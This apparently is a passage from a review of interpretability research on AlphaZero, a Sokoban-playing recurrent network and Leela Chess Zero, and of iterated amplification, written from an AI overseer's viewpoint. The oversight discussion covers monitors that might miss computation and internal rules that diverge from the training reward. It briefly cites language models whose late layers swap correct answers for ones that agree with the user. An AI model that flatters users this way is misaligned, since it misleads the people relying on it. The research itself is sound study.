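(The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16.)

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight gains, two losses and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3, so the average is less certain than reported.

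The larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. The researchers compared each player's score only with that player's earlier score, whereas the student networks had a comparison group that trained on random positions. A similar group of grandmasters would have shown how much players gain from studying any of AlphaZero's games. As Schut and colleagues note, the players may simply have learned to look for more counterintuitive moves. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

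One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into a pawn attack that weakened Black's king, and then retreated to e3. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but without the pawn move the same sacrifice loses. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four afterwards.

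Schut and colleagues describe this concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's. They warn that their descriptions may not capture it fully, and that it isn't clear exactly what the example puzzles have in common. The grandmaster may have learned to predict some of AlphaZero's moves without anyone being able to state the rule behind them. The concept would then be only partly legible to an overseer, who could predict some moves but would have no description to write down or pass on.

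Not every strange move by AlphaZero reflects deeper knowledge. In one endgame it forced a draw, although a grandmaster would have played on at no risk in the hope that the opponent would make a mistake. AlphaZero's training rewards results against an equally strong opponent, so it does not favor one drawing move over another.

The search could also have missed many concepts, because it was limited to sparse vectors that a linear calculation can read and relied on the assumption that a single concept explains each plan.

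### Evaluating a position and organising a plan

Almost all of this evidence is about concepts that evaluate a position, such as "the corridor is blocked" or "White's king is unsafe". A player can work these out from scratch at every move. A subgoal such as "clear the corridor", by contrast, organises several moves around a condition that doesn't hold yet.

A program that has only the evaluation can appear to have the subgoal, because its search will prefer moves that clear the corridor.

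Schut and colleagues' vectors are closer to plans because each must distinguish a whole line of play from its alternatives. But the method reads each position's activations separately. If the preferred line always has more space than the rejected one, a vector that tracks space could satisfy every inequality whether or not the network represents that extra space before the first move. To find a subgoal, researchers would have to read the later condition from the activations for the present position, as they have tried to do with probes for plans in Sokoban.

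### How much remains unknown

AlphaZero trained without human guidance, yet people can understand some of what its network represents. Material and king safety affect who wins at chess, whoever is playing, so representing them helps a network predict results. For the same reason, other systems may represent human concepts where people have already named the things that decide the outcome.

An AI system can represent human concepts and still be hard to predict. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared its policies in a well-known opening position where many players consider two replies equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred the other. An overseer could not predict a network's reply just from knowing that the network represents king safety.

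The grandmaster study suggests that people can learn some of the AlphaZero concepts they don't already share, but none of these experiments measures how much of what AlphaZero has learned is unfamiliar to people. The 97.6% of candidates that failed the first filter can't serve as an estimate, because they may include accidents, duplicates and ideas that earlier versions of AlphaZero already had. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, and most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. Researchers could estimate the unfamiliar part by removing from a layer everything that known concepts can't explain, then measuring how much worse AlphaZero plays.

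Teaching people a system's concepts is also only part of overseeing it. The grandmasters' scores measured agreement with AlphaZero. That is a reasonable standard in chess, because AlphaZero is stronger than they are and winning is clearly defined. If a system's aims were in doubt, people could learn to predict its choices, and even to prefer them, without getting better at judging whether they were good.

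## Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

The most detailed evidence of plans inside a network comes from DRC ("deep repeated ConvLSTM"), which plays Sokoban. DRC takes in the board and outputs a move without a separate search algorithm, so any planning has to happen inside the network. An overseer therefore can't print a tree of the moves it considered, as they could with AlphaZero.

### A network that plays better with time to think

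Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built DRC from standard parts. It has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*. The layers are recurrent, meaning that they carry numbers over between ticks and between moves. Each layer holds 32 *channels*, which are grids of numbers with the same layout as the board. At each tick, the new numbers for a square depend mostly on the old numbers for that square and its neighbours.

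The researchers trained DRC on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. It received rewards for pushing boxes onto targets and for finishing a level, and a small penalty for every step. The researchers did not give it a copy of the rules for simulating moves or program it to plan. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels of the same kind.

Guez and colleagues argued from DRC's behaviour that it plans. When they made it stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and got a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. Without those steps, the copy pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on the levels it needed them to solve.

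DRC also learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. This would look aimless to someone watching only the moves. Most of these circles start in the first five steps of a level, and about 75% of the early ones disappear if the network is first made to stand still for six steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also made the network stand still for the same number of steps instead of walking an individual circle. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same route as before for 30 steps or more.

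### Reading a plan square by square

Better play with more time is only indirect evidence of a plan. Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself with linear probes. They guessed that the network would represent two concepts for each square of the board:

- whether the player will step onto the square again, and if so, from which direction next time
- whether the player will push a box off the square again, and if so, in which direction next time

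Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square to choose among five answers: up, down, left, right and never. Since "never" is right for most squares, a probe could be accurate without detecting any plan. The researchers therefore averaged the F1 score over the five answers. For each answer, this score is 1 if the probe finds every case with no false alarms and 0 if it finds none.

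In the second layer, the probes scored 0.86 for the player's steps and 0.93 for the box pushes. Comparison probes on the raw board scored 0.23 and 0.25. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the probes' input raised the score for box pushes to 0.52 on the raw board but only to 0.95 on the activations, so the network apparently stores its plan for a square at that square.

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read the arrows after each tick. The arrows predicted the network's later actions steadily better as the ticks passed. In Taufeeque and colleagues' copy of the network, a similar probe could predict more than 90% of box pushes 50 steps ahead.

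### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses these arrows by changing them. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box could reach its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route.

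| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the player | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirect a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size often worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the network from it. Their success varied widely between random sets. The evidence for boxes is therefore strong in the third layer and much weaker in the first.

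Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, trying to change individual moves in difficult standard levels. Their probe for box pushes produced the intended push 49% of the time. The failures often involved pushes that would have trapped the box. When they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the rate was 82.5%. For the player's steps, the two rates were only 7% and 21%. In ordinary levels, the player mostly has to go wherever the next push requires, so it makes sense that the box plan has more influence.

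### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the 2024 network constructs these routes. They could read the plan without probes. In some channels, a high value at a square means a box there will go right, and other channels do the same for the other directions and for the player.

The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. They classified 59 as *path channels*, of which 20 track boxes, 10 track the player and 29 combine several directions. Another 16 represent the next move or the positions of objects. They could not label the remaining 21.

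The network builds a route with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies at every square to combine the values there with those of the neighbouring squares. The process has four parts, which run at the same time all over the board:

1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets put positive values next to them, which start the routes.
2. Other kernels extend each route by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than the kernels for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't go on.
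3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the route and erase it.
4. If two directions are active at the same square, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left.

Suppose a route reaches a fork where going straight has a value of 0.8 and turning has a value of 0.4. The route goes straight and runs into a wall, where the value is −1. The negative value spreads back towards the fork. Once it has pulled the value for going straight below 0.4, the route grows in the direction of the turn instead.

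*Bidirectional search* runs a search from each end until the two meet. In the earlier puzzle with a 20-move solution, it could reduce the searching as much as knowing a midpoint would, without anyone having to supply one. DRC learned from reward alone to build its routes from both ends, so each has to cover only part of the distance, though it doesn't examine whole positions one by one.

Some squares need two arrows because two boxes will cross them in different directions. The network stores the later push in a separate long-term channel and moves it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

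### Testing the explanation

If the path channels hold the plan, the network should solve fewer puzzles when they are erased. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by erasing what chosen channels had stored, leaving only what the network could work out again from a single look at the board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

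They also tested the pruning step by searching 512 levels for moments when part of a route collapsed next to a negative value, then making that value positive. This saved the route in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones, where competition between directions also removes routes.

In the most impressive test, the researchers repaired one of the network's failures. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards and failed on a 40 by 40 level because the values along a route faded after 10 to 15 squares. If the explanation is right, stronger kernels should make routes reach further. Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 was enough to solve the level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that at 1.4 the routes got stuck in a loop on a 40 by 40 board.) The network's last stage accepts only 10 by 10 boards,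 so on larger boards the researchers used a small probe to read off the next move.

An automated version of the labelling found path channels and extension kernels in four more copies of the network, each trained from a different random starting point, so the result does not depend on a single training run. Most of the copies also showed the same competition between directions.

### A plan that forms, fails and changes

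Bush and colleagues designed a set of levels to detect the network changing its plan. The small board below follows their design. P is the player, C and D are boxes, and the dots are targets.

```
###########
#   #######
# PC.  D .#
#   #######
#   #######
###########
```

The player should first go round to the square above C, push it down out of the way, enter the corridor and push D onto the far target. The player can then come back and push C up and then right onto the near target, which is next to C's starting square. Pushing C straight onto that target at the start is tempting, but it loses the level because C then blocks the corridor and the player can never get behind D.

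In the longest of these levels, the arrows first show the player stepping to the right into C's square, which would push C onto the near target. At the same time, a second route grows backwards from D along the corridor. The two don't conflict until the second route reaches the corridor's entrance and needs the square where the first plan would put C. The arrow at C then changes, and the new plan has the player push C out of the way before entering.

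If this account is right, longer corridors should require more thinking time, because the route from the far end takes longer to arrive. The network did need more time as corridors got longer. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two at 10 squares, and three at 14.

A person would probably explain the change by saying "don't block the corridor". The network gets the same result when a route reaches a particular square. None of the channel labels describes a blocked corridor or the goal of clearing one, though an unlabelled channel could conceivably track either.

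### How human the plan is

The plan is legible to an overseer, because even a person who has never studied neural networks can look at the arrows and predict where the boxes will go. Working backwards from a goal, as the network does, is a familiar human strategy.

People describe a Sokoban plan as a few stages in order, such as clearing the corridor, storing one box and then fetching the other. DRC's plan instead consists of dozens of single steps and pushes spread over the board, and the network works on many of them at once.

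The plan read from the network mostly lacks the order of the steps. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a whole layer at once to predict the network's action one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The network therefore doesn't seem to store its plan as a list of actions. The long-term and short-term channels give a rough order, but an overseer who sees four complete routes may not be able to tell which box will move first.

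Taufeeque and colleagues have come closest to testing whether the network works in human stages. They used one probe to predict the next box the player will move and another to predict the next target it will fill. The probes had F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.54, respectively. Changing the activations along the probes' directions had the intended effect only about 5% of the time. The network may hold this information in a form that such changes don't affect, but so far there is little evidence that it uses these stages to choose its moves.

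In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain how the network decides to switch from one box to another, which it sometimes does halfway through a route to save walking. Small changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving the player by one square, can change which route it picks.

### A rule that differs from the reward

The network's mechanism suggests that it favours the route that connects first rather than comparing routes by length, even though the training reward penalises every step. This would be hard to notice from play, because routes grow at a limited speed and the first to connect is usually also the shortest.

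Taufeeque and colleagues separated the two by adding two unfinished routes to the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the network took the longer one, which had a higher value when it reached the target. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two squares short, the network took the shorter one.

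The difference is harmless here, but it is a real example of the problem illustrated by the two Sokoban programs that make the same pushes with different aims. An overseer who watched only ordinary levels would conclude that the network minimises steps.

The researchers also present DRC as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. This claim is more debatable than their account of the mechanism. The 2024 study found no sign that the network scores complete plans and picks the best, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in that sense. The 2025 study argues that the values in the path channels serve a similar function, but those values compare directions at a square, not whole plans.

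### How much the grid helped

DRC may be close to the easiest possible case. Its channels have the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for the plan for each square. Sokoban's rules are also local, since a push affects only neighbouring squares. The boxes and targets are obvious places to start a search from each end.

The grid affects how well the network plays as well as how easily researchers can read its plans. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped layers with ordinary recurrent layers, which have no spatial layout, the network solved 74% of levels and did not improve with extra thinking time. Nobody has shown what a plan looks like inside that version, if it has one. Bush and colleagues note that, without a spatial layout, researchers would have to probe a whole layer at once.

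Recurrence seems less essential. Bush and colleagues also studied a ResNet, a network that passes the board through a stack of layers once and keeps no memory. In their 24-layer version, box routes became clearer up to about the tenth layer and the player's route up to about the sixteenth, as though the network planned the pushes before the walking. Of Taufeeque and colleagues' main findings, only the presence of a plan that influences behaviour carried over to their ResNet. Both ResNets still kept the layout of the board.

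The same approach worked less well on a DRC network that Bush and colleagues trained to play Mini PacMan, a game in which the player eats food in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The probe for the player's steps found little until the researchers limited it to the next 16 steps. The network's plans seemed to lead towards attractive things nearby, such as a power pill, and to change often. The researchers suspect that their concepts only correlate with the ones the network uses. They did not report trying to change its plans.

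### What an overseer could do with such a plan

A decomposition scheme could assign each box's route to a separate reviewer, but those reviewers could miss conflicts between routes. On the board with C and D, a reviewer who saw only C's route would approve it because it is a single push onto a target. The mistake is visible only when C's route is compared with D's. With four boxes there are six pairs of routes to compare, and whether two routes conflict can depend on the order of the pushes, which the plan doesn't state clearly. Replaying the whole solution in a simulator would catch the mistake without dividing the plan.

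Reading the internals can warn an overseer before an irreversible push, which checking the finished solution can't do. The overseer would have to choose the moment carefully. When the network starts to pace, the F1 score of Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe is only 51%, compared with 68% at similar points when it isn't pacing. An alarm that went off whenever the arrows led to a plugged corridor would often flag plans that the network was about to drop. Pacing might be a useful sign that the plan hasn't settled. Not every system follows even a settled plan, since a chess network can find a winning move internally and still play another.

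Reading a network this closely took several teams years of work, so overseers would need to automate much of it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms internal plans. Du and Chung had divided the work of Bush and colleagues into 11 findings. The agents, which had no web access, recovered an average of 8.33 of these (76%), while other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19%.

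The agents were probably not just recalling the published study, though their models may have seen it in training. They never found that the network plans from both ends, which the study's abstract mentions. They were better at finding what the network represents than at explaining how it builds and revises a plan. An overseer who relied on them might get an accurate map of arrows without learning that the network usually chooses the first route that connects, and the overseer would need that rule to predict what the network will do on a board unlike those it trained on.

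## Look-ahead in a chess network, and winning moves it finds and then rejects

Plans should be harder to read in a chess network than in the Sokoban one, because a chess piece can act across the whole board and an opponent interferes with every plan. Several teams have looked for plans inside Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained much like AlphaZero. They switch off its search and study the policy network alone, which must choose a move after processing the position once.

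### One token per square

The network is a *transformer*, the design behind most language models. A language model splits text into chunks called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Leela's network has 64 tokens, one for each square of the board, so researchers can examine what it stores for a particular square. The version they have studied most has 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights.

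Each layer has two parts. In the first, *attention heads* carry information between squares. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, and a large weight means that one square takes in a lot of information from the other. The second, *feed-forward* part processes each square separately. After the last layer, the network scores each move using only the numbers at the squares the piece moves from and to.

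*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network, without search, has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. Bots that Sandmann and colleagues later ran there, playing only other bots, reached ratings of 2,100 to 2,300.

### Evidence that the network looks ahead

*Look-ahead* means that the network represents later moves internally and that these representations influence its choice of the present move. To look for it, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the second one by the player who moves first.

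In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information stored at h4.

Researchers test this with *activation patching*. They make a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoils the winning move. They run the network on both boards, then run it on the original again, replacing the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered board. If the winning move's probability falls, that square held information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues chose changes that strongly affected the main network but hardly affected the weaker one, to avoid measuring simple rules of thumb.

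They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the winning move's probability. Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered them by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

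One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's landing square. Setting the one attention weight for that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads each follow the moves of one type of piece, including 22 for knights and 29 for rooks. When the researchers stopped the relevant heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. The network therefore seems to compute what the piece would do once it arrived there.

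A probe also identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in hard positions it gets right, though the evidence may not apply to ordinary positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The square of the opponent's reply mattered surprisingly little, perhaps because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

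### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined the same network's look-ahead over more moves. The head in layer 12 also carries information back from the fifth move, and to some extent from the seventh. Probes for the seventh move were inaccurate but still did better than probes on an untrained network, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

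Cruz also studied 609 positions in which the network gave two moves about equal probability. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is the expected result if the network compares lines, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

However, the mechanism is more specialised than a general search would be. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's landing square and the player then moves elsewhere, and it matters little when the player recaptures on the square where the opponent has just moved. It also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other lines. Cruz could not tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. An overseer would want to know, because a general method of planning should still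 work in unfamiliar positions, but a set of patterns may not.

The heads that matter can also change with the input. Maia-3, a chess transformer that imitates human players, takes a skill rating as one of its inputs. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised that rating from 700 to 2,500 without changing any weights. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the heads that mattered were then on average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. A monitor attached to one head could therefore miss the same computation when the input changes.

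### Splitting the network into features

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to split a whole network into readable parts without first choosing which concepts to look for. They used BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network that also has 15 layers.

A single number inside a network usually contributes to several concepts at once, which makes it hard to interpret. A *sparse replacement layer* is a substitute for one part of the network. Researchers train it to produce nearly the same output from the same input while using very few active units. In BT4, each replacement layer has 16,384 units, called *features*, and only 30 can be active at a square. For the feed-forward parts, the calculation is

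z = the 30 largest entries of (W·x + b), with all others set to 0

output ≈ V·z + d

Here x is the list of numbers for a square, and W, V, b and d are learned in training. Each active feature adds its own fixed pattern to the output, so researchers can remove one feature and see what changes. The attention parts have a similar replacement, where researchers can also see which squares each feature draws on.

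Lin and colleagues guessed what some features detect and wrote a chess rule for each guess. *Precision* is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule. *Recall* is the share of rule-fitting squares where the feature is active.

| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
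| A square the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The rules fit simple features very well and tactical ones loosely. Low recall may mean that the network divides a concept more finely than the rule does. The researchers picked these features as interpretable examples, so the table doesn't show how many other features would fit a rule. They say that some features remain hard to interpret.

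Three players, rated from about 1,000 to over 2,100, also scored the consistency of each feature's activations from 1 to 5. Feed-forward features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's original feed-forward units. The features scored only 2.25 and 2.54 respectively for complexity, so much of what the players could recognise was fairly simple.

To trace a decision, Lin and colleagues removed each active feature in turn and measured how the probability of a chosen move changed. They kept the most influential features and linked those that affected each other. They call the result a *reasoning pathway*.

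The pathways for the network's top two moves are largely separate. The researchers listed the 100 most influential features for each move and found that, on average, 7% of all the listed features were on both lists. This fell to 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. In those positions, removing an early feature changed later features on the same pathway by an average of 67%, but those on the other move's pathway by only 2%. The network therefore seems to evaluate the moves in parallel. Some of this separation follows from the network's design, because it scores each move from just two squares. When both moves started from the same square, the overlap rose to 14%.

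The replacement layers also have errors of up to almost 30% of the size of the original output, so a pathway can miss part of the computation.

### A checkmate in second place

In one position, White can checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, but gave 35.8% to capturing a knight with a pawn, so without search it would have missed the mate. BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, so such failures are rare.

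The network was using the facts that make the checkmate work. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen when it lands on h7. Blocking the flow of information from d3 to h7 in three features lowered the move's probability to 23.4%. Black's rook can't defend h7 because a knight is in the way. Copying the feature for "defended by the rook" onto h7 lowered the move's probability to 9.3%.

White's own pawn on g2 lowered the network's probability of playing the checkmate, even though the pawn has no part in it. Taking the pawn off the board raised the probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn there but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%.

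Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence, and that the pawn shifts it towards a more conservative move. They have excellent evidence that the pawn matters, but much weaker evidence for this explanation. When they changed the later features that supposedly carry the pawn's influence, the moves' probabilities shifted by only two to four percentage points.

### Right moves that disappear

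Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of comparable failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They used the *logit lens*, which reads an answer from the middle of a network by switching off everything the later layers would add and passing the current activations to the output stage. This gives a full set of move probabilities after every layer.

To check that these probabilities are meaningful, the researchers had the policies read from different layers play chess against each other. The policy read before the first layer had a rating of 351. The rating rose to 1,082 at layer 10 and 1,670 at layer 13, the next-to-last layer, and the complete network reached 2,268.

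The researchers call a puzzle *forgotten* if the right move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Using filters similar to those in the earlier study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network could find the rest of the winning line after the right first move. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network preferred a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

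In one of them, the player can sacrifice the queen and give checkmate on the next turn. The network retreats the queen instead.

| Where the researchers read the policy | Queen sacrifice | Queen retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | less than 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

An early layer can find the right move without looking ahead. This sacrifice is also a capture that gives check, and it already ranked first after the first layer, which tends to favour captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles.

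Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. In 86% of those suitable for patching, disturbing the third move's square did more damage than almost all disturbances of a random square. Probes found the third move up to 79% of the time in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones.

It is harder to show that look-ahead produced the answer that the network later dropped. The researchers took puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the one important weight in layer 12 removed the move from first place in 30% of them, and also cutting a similar weight in another head raised this to 44%. Cutting comparable weights elsewhere removed it in fewer than 8%. Look-ahead probably produced the right move in a larger share of the puzzles than these cuts show, since information can take other routes, but in many of the others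 the move may have ranked first because of a simple preference for captures and checks.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the policy chose. Both values are for positions one move later, so they don't show that the network had the answer in the puzzle position. There, the value output averaged 22% for a win and 36% for a loss. After the right move, the figure for a win rose to 76%. The value output reflects the win only after somebody tries the move, so the two outputs do not contradict each other.

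### A preference for cautious chess

Sandmann and colleagues blame "safety priors" for the lost solutions. "Safety" here means cautious chess, such as protecting one's own king and limiting the opponent's threats, and is unrelated to AI safety.

They measured caution with concepts from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation. For each layer and concept, they calculated

Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much that move changes the concept's score. For example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to a move that reduces it by 20, the result is +1. In positions from ordinary games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

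The researchers then made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats by adding a fixed vector to its activations at layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the vector or its strength. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more and failed 129 it had solved before. Random vectors helped much less.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so more aggressive play should help whether or not the network had already found the answer. With the same vector, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before.

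In a second experiment, steering the network towards aggression at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles, and about three quarters of the gain in the right move's log odds appeared only in the final layer. Steering therefore seems to have weakened the late override. If it had mainly helped the network find better moves, the gain should have appeared in earlier layers.

The network probably makes this mistake because it learned from ordinary games that caution usually works, and it applied the same preference to rare positions where caution fails. The training targets do not explain the mistake. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the right move an average of 93% of its visits, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it.

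### An algorithm that does not decide the output

In forgotten puzzles, the network often doesn't play the move that its look-ahead algorithm supports, even though interventions show that the algorithm affects its output. Jenner and colleagues could not have seen this, because they kept only puzzles that the network solved. In those puzzles, an algorithm that merely contributes to the decision looks the same as one that determines it.

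Defenders of this kind of research can reply that the same tools exposed the problem, which would not have been visible from the network's moves alone. Researchers used the logit lens to find the lost solutions, brought most of them back by steering, and took further measurements to narrow down where they were lost. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the final feed-forward part.

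I think the reply is right, but it depends on having puzzles with known solutions, because without a known solution an overseer can't tell a harmful override from a useful correction. Across the forgotten and solved puzzles, the final layer replaced a right move with a wrong one about 3,800 times and a wrong move with a right one about 5,500 times. Using the next-to-last layer's move whenever the two layers disagreed would therefore have given worse results.

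Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they checked, but ran the steering experiments on only one. They also have no detailed account of how the final layer carries out the override.

### Dividing the work and reading the internals

Separate pathways for rival moves could let a decomposition scheme assign each reviewer one move to check. In BT4's missed checkmate, a reviewer could confirm that the network had registered the bishop's protection and the blocked rook, and approve that part of its reasoning, but would have little reason to ask about the pawn on g2. Somebody would also have to review how the network weighs the moves against each other, which is the step researchers understand least.

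Similarly, an overseer who reads a model's internals cannot predict its action just by finding a plan. The overseer also has to trace the plan to the output and look for anything that could override it. The same problem may arise outside chess. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies of language models in which correct answers appear in middle layers, but late layers replace them with false answers copied from examples in the prompt or with answers that agree with the user.

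Overrides also make it risky to judge a system's abilities by its answers alone. Leela's policy network fails all 8,648 forgotten puzzles, but with a search of up to 800 positions, the same network finds the right first move in 98% of them.

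## Making the system itself work in steps a person can check

An overseer who divides up a finished network's computation is limited to the pieces that training produced. Developers could instead choose the pieces first and train the system to work through them. This approach relies on *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small questions, giving each to a worker who doesn't need to see the whole problem, and combining the answers.

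### A person with many assistants

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned this idea into a training method called *iterated amplification*. A person splits a question into parts, copies of a model answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly, without the person or the other copies.

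At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions the person can answer alone. Once it has learned to answer those, the person can use its answers to handle slightly harder questions, and the process repeats.

For example, someone comparing two plans for a city's transit system might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. They might then split cost into construction and maintenance. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much risk to accept, and the model is supposed to learn these along with the facts.

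Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy tasks, using a hand-written program to split the problems. In one task, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model must work out where an item ends up after many applications. For 12 applications, the program splits the problem into finding where the item is after six, then finding where it ends up after six more from there.

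The model learned all five tasks, with at most a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers. Training took about twice as much computation per question but needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split realistic questions.

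However, the finished model doesn't work in these steps. It learns to answer in one go, possibly by a completely different method. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important, because solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole. But it means the person has supervised how the training answers were produced, not how the finished model reaches its own. To keep the steps visible, developers would have to keep using the whole team.

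### The parallel with AlphaZero

Paul Christiano compared this method with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, in a 2017 essay, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. In both, a slow process improves on a model's quick guess, the model learns to imitate the result, and the improved model makes the slow process stronger.

| | AlphaZero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | The network's policy and value | The model answering alone |
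| Slow improvement | Search over moves | A person combining answers from copies of the model |
| Standard of success | The rules of the game | The person's judgment |
| Intermediate steps | Need not mean anything to a person | Must make sense to the person |

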